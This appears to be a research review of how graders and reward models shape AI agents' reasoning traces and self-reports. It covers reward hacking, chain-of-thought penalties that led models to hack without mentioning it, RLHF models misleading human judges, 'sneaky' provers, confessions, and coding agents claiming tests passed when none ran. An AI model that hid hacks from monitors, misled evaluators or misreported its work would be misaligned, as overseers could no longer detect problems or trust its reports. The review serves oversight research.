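Developers often check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose a reward model adds up three features of an answer, namely its length, its expressed confidence and its true quality, and gives them equal weight. A correction removes length from the sum. If the features follow a bell curve in the language model's original answers and β = 1, then the correction changes the result of training as follows, in standard deviations:

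change in average confidence = −(correlation between length and confidence)

change in average quality = −(correlation between length and quality)

These correlations are calculated across the language model's own original answers. In one model, longer answers might be better (a correlation of 0.5) and less confident (−0.5). The correction makes that model's answers worse by half a standard deviation and more confident by the same amount. In another model, longer answers might be worse (−0.5) and no more or less confident. The same correction improves that model's answers without changing their confidence.

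The test answers are the same whichever language model the developer trains, so the corrected reward model gets the same test results in both cases. Yet it harms one language model and helps the other. Adding more test answers or measuring more features of them doesn't help, because the missing information is about how the language model writes. The proof doesn't rule out testing on answers sampled from the language model itself, but these become unreliable if training leads to answers that the original model rarely wrote.

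The practical solution is to train briefly with the corrected reward, or use it to select among a model's answers, and then check the results for accuracy, length, confidence and agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models and found that none reported enough to show that a correction had worked without side effects. Twelve reported better answers after training but did not check for all the likely side effects.

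They also retested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across all answers to general chatbot requests, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection and training compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. One reward model had mildly favoured long answers, and after the correction it penalised them more strongly than it had favoured them. When another reward model was used to pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Fein and colleagues' method of removing an internal direction did better overall, but it also made one of the five reward models choose worse answers to the chatbot requests.

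### Models as judges and graders of reasoning

Developers increasingly use a general language model as a judge to compare answers or check them against a list. Early judges were clearly biased towards long answers. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, in which GPT-4 often chose a long wrong answer over a short correct one. Most of the direct tests that Lamparth and colleagues cite date from 2023 to 2025, so current judges may behave differently. The tests also suggest that models and people respond to length differently, so a correction based on one may not suit the other.

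Statistical adjustments only partly correct for answer length. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic comparison of language models, has a version that adjusts its results for length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) still moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29% by instructing it to write shorter or longer answers.

Grading answers against a list of criteria can reward length even when the judge has no preference for longer answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained on medical and scientific questions, with another model deciding which criteria each answer met. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the experiment, 90.2% of the marks were for including something and the rest were for avoiding something. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to be longer. This is to be expected,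 since an extra paragraph can earn marks for inclusion and seldom loses any.

Much of the credit was also undeserved. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited criteria that a stronger panel of judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The trained model often met only part of a criterion, or touched on the right topic without making the required point. Judges who did not see the list rated its answers about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. These ratings came from a single training run. A stronger grader reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

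Some models grade each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in mathematical solutions by repeating text or having a model rewrite them in more words, while keeping the reasoning the same. The grading models gave the longer versions higher scores. An agent's work also consists of many steps, so this bias could matter if a developer graded the agent's explanation of each one.

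Zheng and colleagues built a correction that combines a length penalty with a second model trained to estimate how much of each score is due to wordiness. They used the corrected grader to choose among 16 solutions written by Llama-3-70B. Average accuracy on two sets of problems rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the chosen solutions were 41% shorter. A length penalty alone shortened them by 10% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

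This result is much more encouraging than Lamparth and colleagues', but the tasks were different. Choosing among 16 existing solutions gives a model no opportunity to learn a new way of scoring well. The researchers could also check the answers to the mathematics problems, whereas much of what a good agent report should contain can't be checked against a known answer.

### From answers to agent reports

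These experiments graded answers to questions, and none tested the effect of requiring logs, justifications or self-reports. Applying their findings to agents' records is therefore an inference, which is stronger for some records than others.

Action logs should be unaffected, since the agent doesn't write them. Self-reports and justifications are more likely to be affected, but only if they influence a score. A coding agent trained purely on whether its program passes the tests gets no extra reward for a longer closing message. If a person or model also grades the message, the grader's biases can shape it. One such bias would be people's greater confidence in longer explanations, which later experiments examine.

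Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents' self-reports were very short, which is no evidence that the agents already pad them. Brevity may be the more relevant problem. Newer reward models give padded answers lower scores, which could contribute to it. Developers may also have trained or instructed the agents to be brief, and the session records aren't enough to tell these causes apart.

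The penalty on hedging is a greater concern for reports than for trivia, because a reviewer needs to know which parts of the work the agent is unsure about. In the rate-limiting task, a developer who reads "I think this follows the guidelines, but I'm not certain that it covers internal traffic" knows to check internal traffic. If training lowers the score for such sentences, a shorter and more confident report may leave out what the reviewer most needs.

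Fein and colleagues tested a stock expression of doubt, however, and not direct statements such as "I did not run the integration tests". A grader might score that sentence highly for candour or poorly for admitting incomplete work, and the experiments on hedging don't show which. They also don't cover an operator who asks for a report of under 100 words, because an instruction doesn't retrain the model. The word limit still forces the agent to leave things out, and what it drops may depend on earlier training.

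The rubric experiment suggests that training with a checklist for reports could encourage agents to mention every item, even those irrelevant to the task. Giving marks for what a report rightly leaves out would reduce this incentive, but only if the grader can compare the report with the log.

Researchers could test the inference by training copies of one coding agent on the same tasks and changing only how they grade the closing message. One copy would receive no grade for the message, another would receive a grade from a reward model, and a third would receive that grade minus a length penalty. Researchers could then use the logs to count the failed or skipped checks that each copy left out of its reports. Counting only words would miss the kind of damage that Lamparth and colleagues found, since their penalised models wrote shorter answers as intended.

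## Training experiments on graded reasoning and self-reports

A user can still check an answer when the grader rewards length. Overseers read reasoning traces and self-reports to find out what the model did, and they often have no such way to check them. If a developer grades these records, a model can earn a higher score by behaving better or by describing the same behaviour differently. Several training experiments have measured which happens.

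### A penalty that reached the reasoning trace

Developers often penalise reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task, such as deleting a test that the program fails. In October 2026, Google disclosed a training run in which it had accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's reasoning trace. The model could then avoid the penalty by hacking less or just by writing less about its hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

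Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that didn't produce a released model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

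The second and third figures suggest that openly discussed hacks fell by much less than 61%, which is how the first figure could be read. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
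| Hacking-related words (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |

On this estimate, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, but in fewer words. Someone reading the traces would have missed about four times as many hacks as before. Someone who only counted hacking-related words would have thought the problem had more than halved, when it had grown.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the trace. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison is weaker evidence about the hacks themselves, because hacks can become more common in any training run that rewards them.

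These figures are evidence of omission, but not of text written to suit a particular reader, because the penalty may simply have made certain words less likely.

### Light and heavy training

Researchers at OpenAI had found the same problem in 2025, in an experiment designed to look for it. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read its traces for signs of hacking. As long as GPT-4o's verdicts didn't affect training, it caught about 95% of the main kinds of hack, compared with about 60% for a monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

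The researchers then made the verdicts part of the reward. With a little training, the agent became more capable and hacked less. After much more training, it still hacked, but its traces no longer showed that it intended to.

The formula from the experiments on length, new chance ∝ old chance × e^(score/β), helps explain why the amount of training matters, since a smaller β lets training change the model more. Suppose a model initially works properly 80% of the time, hacks and mentions it in its trace 18% of the time, and hacks silently 2% of the time. Proper work succeeds half the time, for an average score of 0.5. A silent hack always scores 1, while a hack the model mentions scores 0.3 after a penalty of 0.7.

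| | Mentioned hacks, no penalty | Silent hacks, no penalty | Mentioned hacks, with penalty | Silent hacks, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| β = 1 | 26% | 3% | 15% | 3% |
| β = 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| β = 0.1 | 88% | 10% | 1% | 78% |

In this invented example, the penalty always reduces the total number of hacks. With light training, it has almost no downside because silent hacks remain rare. With β = 0.25, total hacking is about a third of what it would be without the penalty, but silent hacks have more than doubled. In the last row, a monitor reading the traces would find a hack in 1% of sessions and miss hacks in another 78%.

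A developer who cares only about the number of hacks would therefore keep the penalty. One who also needs the trace to investigate incidents might drop it and accept visible hacks in 88% of sessions, because those hacks are easy to find and fix before release.

The example assumes that a model can hack just as well without writing about it, which won't be true of every task. A complicated hack may take several steps of reasoning, and a model that can't do those steps without writing them down has to either reveal them or give up the hack.

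### Grading that leaves the trace informative

Not all grading of a trace has this effect. Another group of researchers proposed that the result depends on whether the text the grader rewards conflicts with the reasoning the task needs. They tested the idea on two tasks. One required a model to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state, and the other involved planting a backdoor, a hidden weakness, in a program. When a model is rewarded for writing down each state of the coin, the text it writes improves both the trace and the answer. If it is instead penalized for mentioning the coin, it still has to keep track of the state, so it learns to do so without saying so in the trace. The theory correctly predicted which pairs of rewards would make the reasoning harder to monitor.

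This suggests that a developer could safely reward an agent's trace for listing the files a change will affect, since the list helps with the work. Penalising any mention of a skipped test is more dangerous, because the agent can skip the test without mentioning it.

Developers sometimes grade the trace without knowing it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace). In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6, and a miscommunication exposed traces from Opus 4.

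Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the earlier error. That seems fair, since a repeated error is hard to dismiss as bad luck. But the 8% figure covers all traces that a grader could see, and an exposed trace affects the model only if the grader's score depends on the trace's contents. The effect on Anthropic's models could have ranged from negligible to serious.

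*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever among others, described readable reasoning as promising but possibly fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Adopting a rule against grading reasoning traces is one such decision. Google's and Anthropic's accidents suggest that the rule also needs an automatic check on what each grader can see.

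### Readable reasoning in late 2026

Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will be informative. Many developers train reasoning models on outcomes alone. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that an outcome-only grader gives the same score to a rigorous derivation and to a guess with an invented explanation.

This training can make reasoning easier to monitor, at least at first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined this improvement in several model families and found that it depended heavily on the training data. Varied data that included practice in following instructions helped most. Models that became better at solving problems did not necessarily become easier to monitor.

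OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two properties that could make reasoning traces less useful to an overseer. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. If it can do a task that way, the trace may leave out the reasoning that matters. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. A model with little control over its trace would presumably struggle to hide anything in it.

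OpenAI found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, can increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI acknowledges that neither this ability nor controllability directly measures how well models can be monitored, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

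This is less reassuring than OpenAI's earlier work on controllability, which found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces. In two families of openly available models, controllability rose somewhat with size but fell quickly with further training and longer reasoning. Both results can be true, since the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what it rewards and which data it uses. Further training therefore won't necessarily keep controllability low.

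Models from different companies also vary in how much control they have over their reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most control of any current model, and nobody noticed when it came out because the test for this did not yet exist.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests many leading models before their release, warned in December 2026 that several properties overseers depend on are weakening. Its publication *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have better control over what their reasoning shows when asked to change it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

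Traces remain valuable despite this. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that can read a model's reasoning do better than those that see only its actions, and that most leading models are fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. The institute believes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. An overseer can therefore still learn a lot when a trace mentions a problem, but a trace that mentions none is less reassuring.

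### Answers that persuade their graders

Besides leaving things out, text can score well by becoming more convincing to the people who judge it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of the preference training described earlier.

Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some judged answers to questions about a long passage, and others judged computer programs. The researchers knew which answers were correct, so they could measure the model's accuracy separately from the participants' ability to judge its answers.

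Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model more often invented evidence or cited only the parts of the passage that supported its answer. Its programs became harder to read, and some passed the simple tests participants tried but failed other tests.

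Unlike Google's results, these bear on whether text fits its reader, because the researchers measured how the text affected people. Those who read it made more mistakes. As with defensive documentation, though, the model may have had no idea what would persuade a person.

The size of the effect is in doubt. Other researchers later reviewed the code and reported bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they didn't find the effect. The original figures are therefore best treated as an example of what a badly flawed reward can produce, not as an estimate of the effect of ordinary preference training.

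In another version, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with a perfect one. The model earned reward on the reading questions only if its answer was right, and on the programs only if they passed every test. Accuracy improved, but participants' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many participants said they were unsure.

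This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a contractor whose best contract has no bonus for the part of the job that is easy to see. Removing the explanation from the grade took away the reward for misleading people, as their model would predict, but it also took away any reward for helping people check the answer. The approval rate was not a good measure of the work in either version, since it rose without accuracy improving and then barely moved when accuracy did improve.

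### Explanations for a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward explanations that are easy to check without also rewarding misleading ones. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems with known answers, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

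The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" prover it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. If a is the verifier's estimate that a solution is correct, between 0 and 1, then the rewards in simplified form are:

| | Solution is correct | Solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful prover | a | 0 |
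| Sneaky prover | 0 | a |

If the helpful prover writes a correct solution that skips several steps, the verifier might give it a score of 0.4. Showing the missing steps might raise the score to 0.9. The helpful prover is rewarded for a convincing solution only if it is correct. The researchers then train a new verifier on both provers' solutions, including the ones that fooled the previous verifier, and repeat the process.

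Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The training also changed how well people could check solutions, although no person had graded them during training. As training went on, participants with limited time judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's work less accurately.

The sneaky prover's results show that a model can learn to write text that misleads people just by practising on a small model. The researchers rewarded the prover for misleading the small model, which avoids the doubts about the RLHF experiment but makes the result less relevant to ordinary training. Since both provers' skills carried over to people, the small verifier and the human participants probably found many of the same features convincing.

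Training for correct, checkable solutions achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. But people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they checked solutions from a model trained heavily for correctness alone. A reviewer with an hour for each problem might prefer the more accurate model, but with only a minute might be better off with the one that is easier to check.

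One later proposal to reduce the tax divides the work between two models. The first is trained only to solve the problem correctly, and the second rewrites its solution so that a weak checker can follow it. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a separate program or model that writes the report from the action log. This would protect the agent's performance, but the report could describe only what the log contains and might introduce new mistakes.

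Kirchner and colleagues' method also requires knowing which solutions are correct. This is easy to determine in school mathematics but much harder for a claim that a new feature follows the company's guidelines. Some claims in a self-report are easier to check. For example, a developer could compare statements about opening the guidelines or running the tests with the action log, and reward clear statements only when they match it.

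### Self-reports graded only for honesty

OpenAI tried a different approach in December 2025. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a "confession", a second message that lists the explicit and implied instructions, assesses whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainty.

A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. Suppose the agent in the rate-limiting task never opens the guidelines but earns a high score by claiming in its closing message to have followed them. If it then admits in its confession that it never opened the guidelines, it earns a high honesty score and keeps the score for its closing message.

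If the developer added the two scores and penalised the violations that the model admitted, the incentive would reverse. An admission that gained 1 point for honesty and lost 2 for the violation would leave the model worse off than saying nothing. The same problem would arise if the developer kept the scores separate at first but later used confessions to decide which answers to penalise.

OpenAI tested the method in about a dozen settings designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as hacking tests or ignoring instructions. In nearly all of them, the model admitted at least half of its violations. On average, it broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4% of cases.

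That average may be less impressive than it sounds, because it depends on how often the model misbehaved. A model that broke instructions in 5% of cases and admitted almost none of those violations would score about the same as one that broke them in 44% of cases and admitted nine violations out of ten. The share of violations that the model admits is more useful to an overseer.

OpenAI also used a weak, exploitable grader to train the model's main answers. The model learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions remained honest about doing so. This is encouraging because the main answers were under the kind of pressure that makes normal self-reports unreliable.

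The model seems not to have recognised most of the violations that its confessions missed. A model that misunderstands an instruction will sincerely report having followed it, and training for honesty can't fix that. The confessions also included false alarms, often because the model was unsure what an instruction required and reported a possible violation to be safe.

Those false alarms matter to the reviewer, especially when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks an instruction in 100 of 1,000 sessions, admits 80 of these violations, and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other 900 sessions. The reviewer receives 125 admissions, of which 80 are real. Ignoring the other 875 sessions means missing 20 violations, but this is still much better than reading 1,000 reports. If the agent breaks an instruction in only 10 of 1,000 sessions and the rates stay the same, the reviewer receives about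 58 admissions, of which only 8 are real.

OpenAI presented confessions as a proof of concept, and they don't stop the bad behaviour. In 2026, another group extended the idea by training agents built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 to call a reporting tool whenever they deceived their users. In situations unlike those in training, fewer harmful actions went undetected than when a separate model of similar ability monitored the agent. Because the agent reports during the work rather than confessing afterwards, a reviewer could intervene before any harm occurs.

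Both methods rely on an honesty grader that can tell when a report is wrong. If the grader sees only the main answer and the confession, it may reward a plausible admission of a minor fault over an accurate account of a serious one. Giving it the action log would help it catch omissions that show up there, such as a skipped test, but not cases where a test ran and the agent misunderstood it.

### Changing what the agent must report

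The training experiments change the grader, which someone overseeing an agent usually can't do. An overseer can instead ask for a justification before each action, a completed checklist or a report of at most 100 words. Very few experiments have given the same agent the same tasks with different reporting requirements and measured success, cost and report accuracy. None of the work described here measured all three.

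*Monitoring Monitorability* comes closest, though it concerns reasoning rather than reports. It found that longer reasoning traces are typically easier to monitor, and that a monitor does better if it can ask the agent follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind the replies. A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more compute in total. The monitor in these experiments was another model, and a person with limited time might not benefit from longer traces in the same way.

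Renze and Guven found in 2024 that telling GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reason concisely cut the length of their responses by about half with a negligible effect on overall accuracy, though GPT-3.5's performance on math problems fell by about 28%. Weaker models may have needed the extra words to work out the answer. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than writing reports. Newer reasoning models also do much of their reasoning before they begin the visible answer, so limiting the length of the final report would probably affect them less.

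If a company required a 40-word justification before each of the 65 or so tool calls in an average coding session, the agent would write about 2,600 extra words. At the reading speed implied by Passi and Singh's trivia-question example, a reviewer would need about 11 minutes to read them. The agent could write them much faster, so the reviewer would spend nearly all of the extra time, unless nobody read the justifications.

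The effect on the work itself is harder to predict. A justification written before an action becomes part of the text the agent works from, so it could reveal a mistake in time to avoid it, or commit the agent to a bad plan. A checklist might remind the agent to open the guidelines, or lead it to claim it had without opening them, especially if its training rewarded complete-looking answers. A report requested after the work is finished can affect that work only if the agent knew from the start that the request was coming.

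Detecting small effects would also take large experiments. If an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks and a reporting requirement reduces this to 67%, researchers would need roughly 3,800 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number. Checking the reports adds more work, because someone has to compare every claim with what the agent did.

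## Comparisons of agents' reports with their action logs

Checking agents' reports against their logs by hand would take too long for thousands of sessions, so researchers use programs and language models for most of the matching. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this in September 2026 for their 5,851 coding sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls. They did not vary what the developers demanded, so the results describe the reports agents usually write, not how a reporting requirement changes them.

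### How much of the log a report covers

A language model first split each agent's final message into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program matched it to the first log entry containing that name, and the language model tried to match the rest. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

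Suppose the agent in the rate-limiting task takes ten actions. It reads the company's guidelines, the list of routes and a settings file, and searches for an existing limiter. It then writes the limiter, connects it to the route, runs the tests, fixes a mistake they reveal, runs them again and lists the changed files. The message "Added a token bucket on POST /api/orders" refers to one action, so omission is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. If the agent adds that the limiter follows the guidelines and that the tests pass, the message refers to three actions and omission falls to 0.7.

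Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 real sessions, which means that reports referred to 9.4% of actions on average. The score is high partly because reports make few claims and the method matches each claim to at most one action. A claim such as "I updated all eleven handlers" would count as a reference to one action, although it covers eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. The median score was 0.949, equivalent to mentioning three actions out of 59.

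Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, or how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading or writing a file. They scored the list with an F1 score, which penalises both wrong entries and missing ones:

F1 = 2 × (correctly listed actions) / (actions listed + actions in the log)

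The model might list one read, one write and one command from the three-claim message above. All three are correct, so the score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 10) = 0.46. In the real sessions, the average score was 0.20 and the median was 0.14.

The paper describes this as recovering about a fifth of the log, but an F1 score isn't a share of the log. Against a log of 59 actions, a list of four or five entries scores between 0.13 and 0.16 even if every entry is correct. The median score is therefore about what an accurate but very short report would get, and both measures mainly reflect how brief the reports were.

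Brevity also poorly predicted whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

### What a good report leaves out

Most of an agent's actions don't belong in its report. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 1,177 steps that web agents took in 96 tasks, such as finding the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. Two researchers marked the steps that someone would need in order to trace or verify the answer, and these made up 25% of the total. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading home pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

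If the same share applied to coding, about 15 of the 59 actions in a typical session would matter to someone checking the result. A report could group many of those and cover them in a few sentences. The report on the rate-limiting task could leave out the settings file, the search that found nothing and the first test run, which the second replaced, but it should keep the guidelines, the new limiter and the final test result.

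A good report should also mention relevant work that the agent didn't do, such as testing internal traffic. In the coding sessions, the agent mentioned something it hadn't done in only 5.3% of its claims.

Some of what readers want isn't in the log. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) studied 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects. Developers particularly valued an explanation of the code and the purpose of the change. The best predictor of acceptance was a statement of what kind of feedback the author wanted. An agent that listed all 59 of its actions would have an omission of zero but might include none of this information, so rewarding low omission in training would be a mistake.

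### Drift towards the plan

An agent often announces a plan and then does something else. To compare the plan, log and report, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each to a sequence of six action types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, organising the work and everything else. Let P, L and R be the sequences for the plan, log and report, and let |P| be the number of steps in the plan. LCS(P, L) is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both P and L in the same order, with gaps allowed. Then

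divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

drift = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order. Drift, which the paper calls "repair", is positive if the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read the guidelines, write the limiter and run the tests, but stops after writing the limiter. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If the report mentions all three steps, all of them match the plan but only two match the log, so drift is also 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If the report mentions only the reading and writing, both steps match the plan and the log, so drift is 0.

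Average divergence in the real sessions was 0.36, and agents dropped 28% of their planned steps. Divergence had no relation to whether the developer later corrected the code, so it was not a sign of bad work. Median drift was zero, and 39% of reports fitted the plan better than the log. Drift rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to fit the log at least as well as the plan when agents kept to their plans, but tended to fit the abandoned plan better when agents departed furthest from it.

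Part of this relationship may arise because the formulas for divergence and drift use the same log. If the log contains no commands, a planned test run adds to divergence and a reported test run adds to drift. A log with few kinds of action could therefore raise both numbers even if the plan had no influence on the report. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the relationship, but that adjustment doesn't account for which kinds of action are missing. The result still gives reviewers a good reason to check the log for planned steps, since a step the agent dropped may reappear in its report.

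### Claims of checks that never ran

Some individual claims are more troubling than the averages. These come from a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

| Claim in the report | Relevant actions in the log | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reading files and searching their text, but no test run | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Three edits and a check of which files had changed, but no push | No |
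| "Created PR #117." | Looking at the results of an automated build, but no command to create a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

The claim "All tests pass," made when no tests had run, has the form of performative compliance. If a developer requires passing tests before accepting a change, the claim meets the requirement on paper, and the developer has to open the log to discover that it is false. Other reports included figures, such as "added 62 new tests," that nothing in the session could confirm.

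These examples don't show that the agent intended to deceive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that it may have treated the work as finished without observing that it was. Coding sessions often end with a line about passing tests, so a model may also write one because that is the usual ending. Someone might have created pull request 117 in an earlier session, in which case the claim would be wrong only about when it happened and who did it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the agent's conditions, for example by showing it its own log before it reports.

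The language model that matched claims to actions judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported. The researchers drew no conclusion from this figure because the model was a poor judge. They hid its verdicts on 99 claims and judged the claims again by hand. The two sets of judgements agreed on 55 of the 99. Given how often each judged a claim supported, they would have agreed on about 45 by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement:

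κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The model was also more lenient than the hand check, accepting 37 claims that the hand check rejected and rejecting only 7 that it accepted. The researchers therefore regard 35.3% as a lower bound. But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. About a third of all claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed, which a list of actions often can't confirm. The hand check found 63 of the 99 claims unsupported, but that isn't a usable estimate either, because the sample included only claims that the simple matching rules couldn't handle.

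### Reports that developers disputed

Another way to find inaccurate reports is to look for developers who objected to them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass discarded nearly half the results for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

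In 22.6% of the episodes (about 3,640), the agent had misreported its work, typically by announcing success too early. That is roughly one episode for every six sessions, although some sessions had several. The true number of misreports must be higher, because the method misses false claims that the developer did not notice, or fixed without mentioning. About 5,800 of the sessions come from the same collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the data overlap, although the methods differ.

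In about 28% of the misreporting episodes, or roughly 1,000, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. Tang and colleagues describe agents that said they had met a developer's condition when the conversation showed they hadn't. Such a report is closer to performative compliance than an unprompted "All tests pass" is, because the developer had stated a requirement. But it doesn't show that stating the requirement made a false report more likely.

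Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers made fewer objections per message, but misreporting made up a growing share of those objections. When the researchers analyzed code editor and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was statistically significant, which makes the overall growth less certain.

Agents rarely correct these problems without being prompted. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself in 3%, and the developer had to object in 91%.

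### Descriptions of code changes

When an agent submits a pull request, the description is the agent's own account of its work, written for people who may not have seen the session. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by six agents to make software faster, across 582 projects. They detected no difference between the descriptions of accepted and rejected changes.

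Differences in how often coding agents' changes are accepted may not be due to how the agents describe them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists, and 82.6% of its requests were accepted, with a median time to close of 0.02 hours. GitHub's Copilot wrote wordier descriptions, which attracted the most comments. Its acceptance rate was 43%, and its median time to close was 13 hours. But 0.02 hours is little more than a minute, which is hardly enough time to review anything, so many of the people who accepted Codex's changes had probably seen the work already. Codex's changes were also smaller.

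A project's previous decisions predicted acceptance much better. In Qi and colleagues' data, acceptance ranged from 33% in projects that had merged few of agents' other changes to 84% in those that had merged most of them.

Agents' descriptions of their code changes usually match the code in a broad sense. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found consistently high similarity in meaning between the two. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found serious mismatches in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests. The study used a program that looked for simple signs, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed. The program missed nearly half of the mismatches that people found in a validation sample, so the real rate could be higher. It also compared descriptions with code, not logs, so it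 couldn't detect a false claim that the tests had passed.

Among the mismatches classified by hand, the most common problem was a description of changes that weren't in the code (45%). In another 22%, the description left out significant changes.

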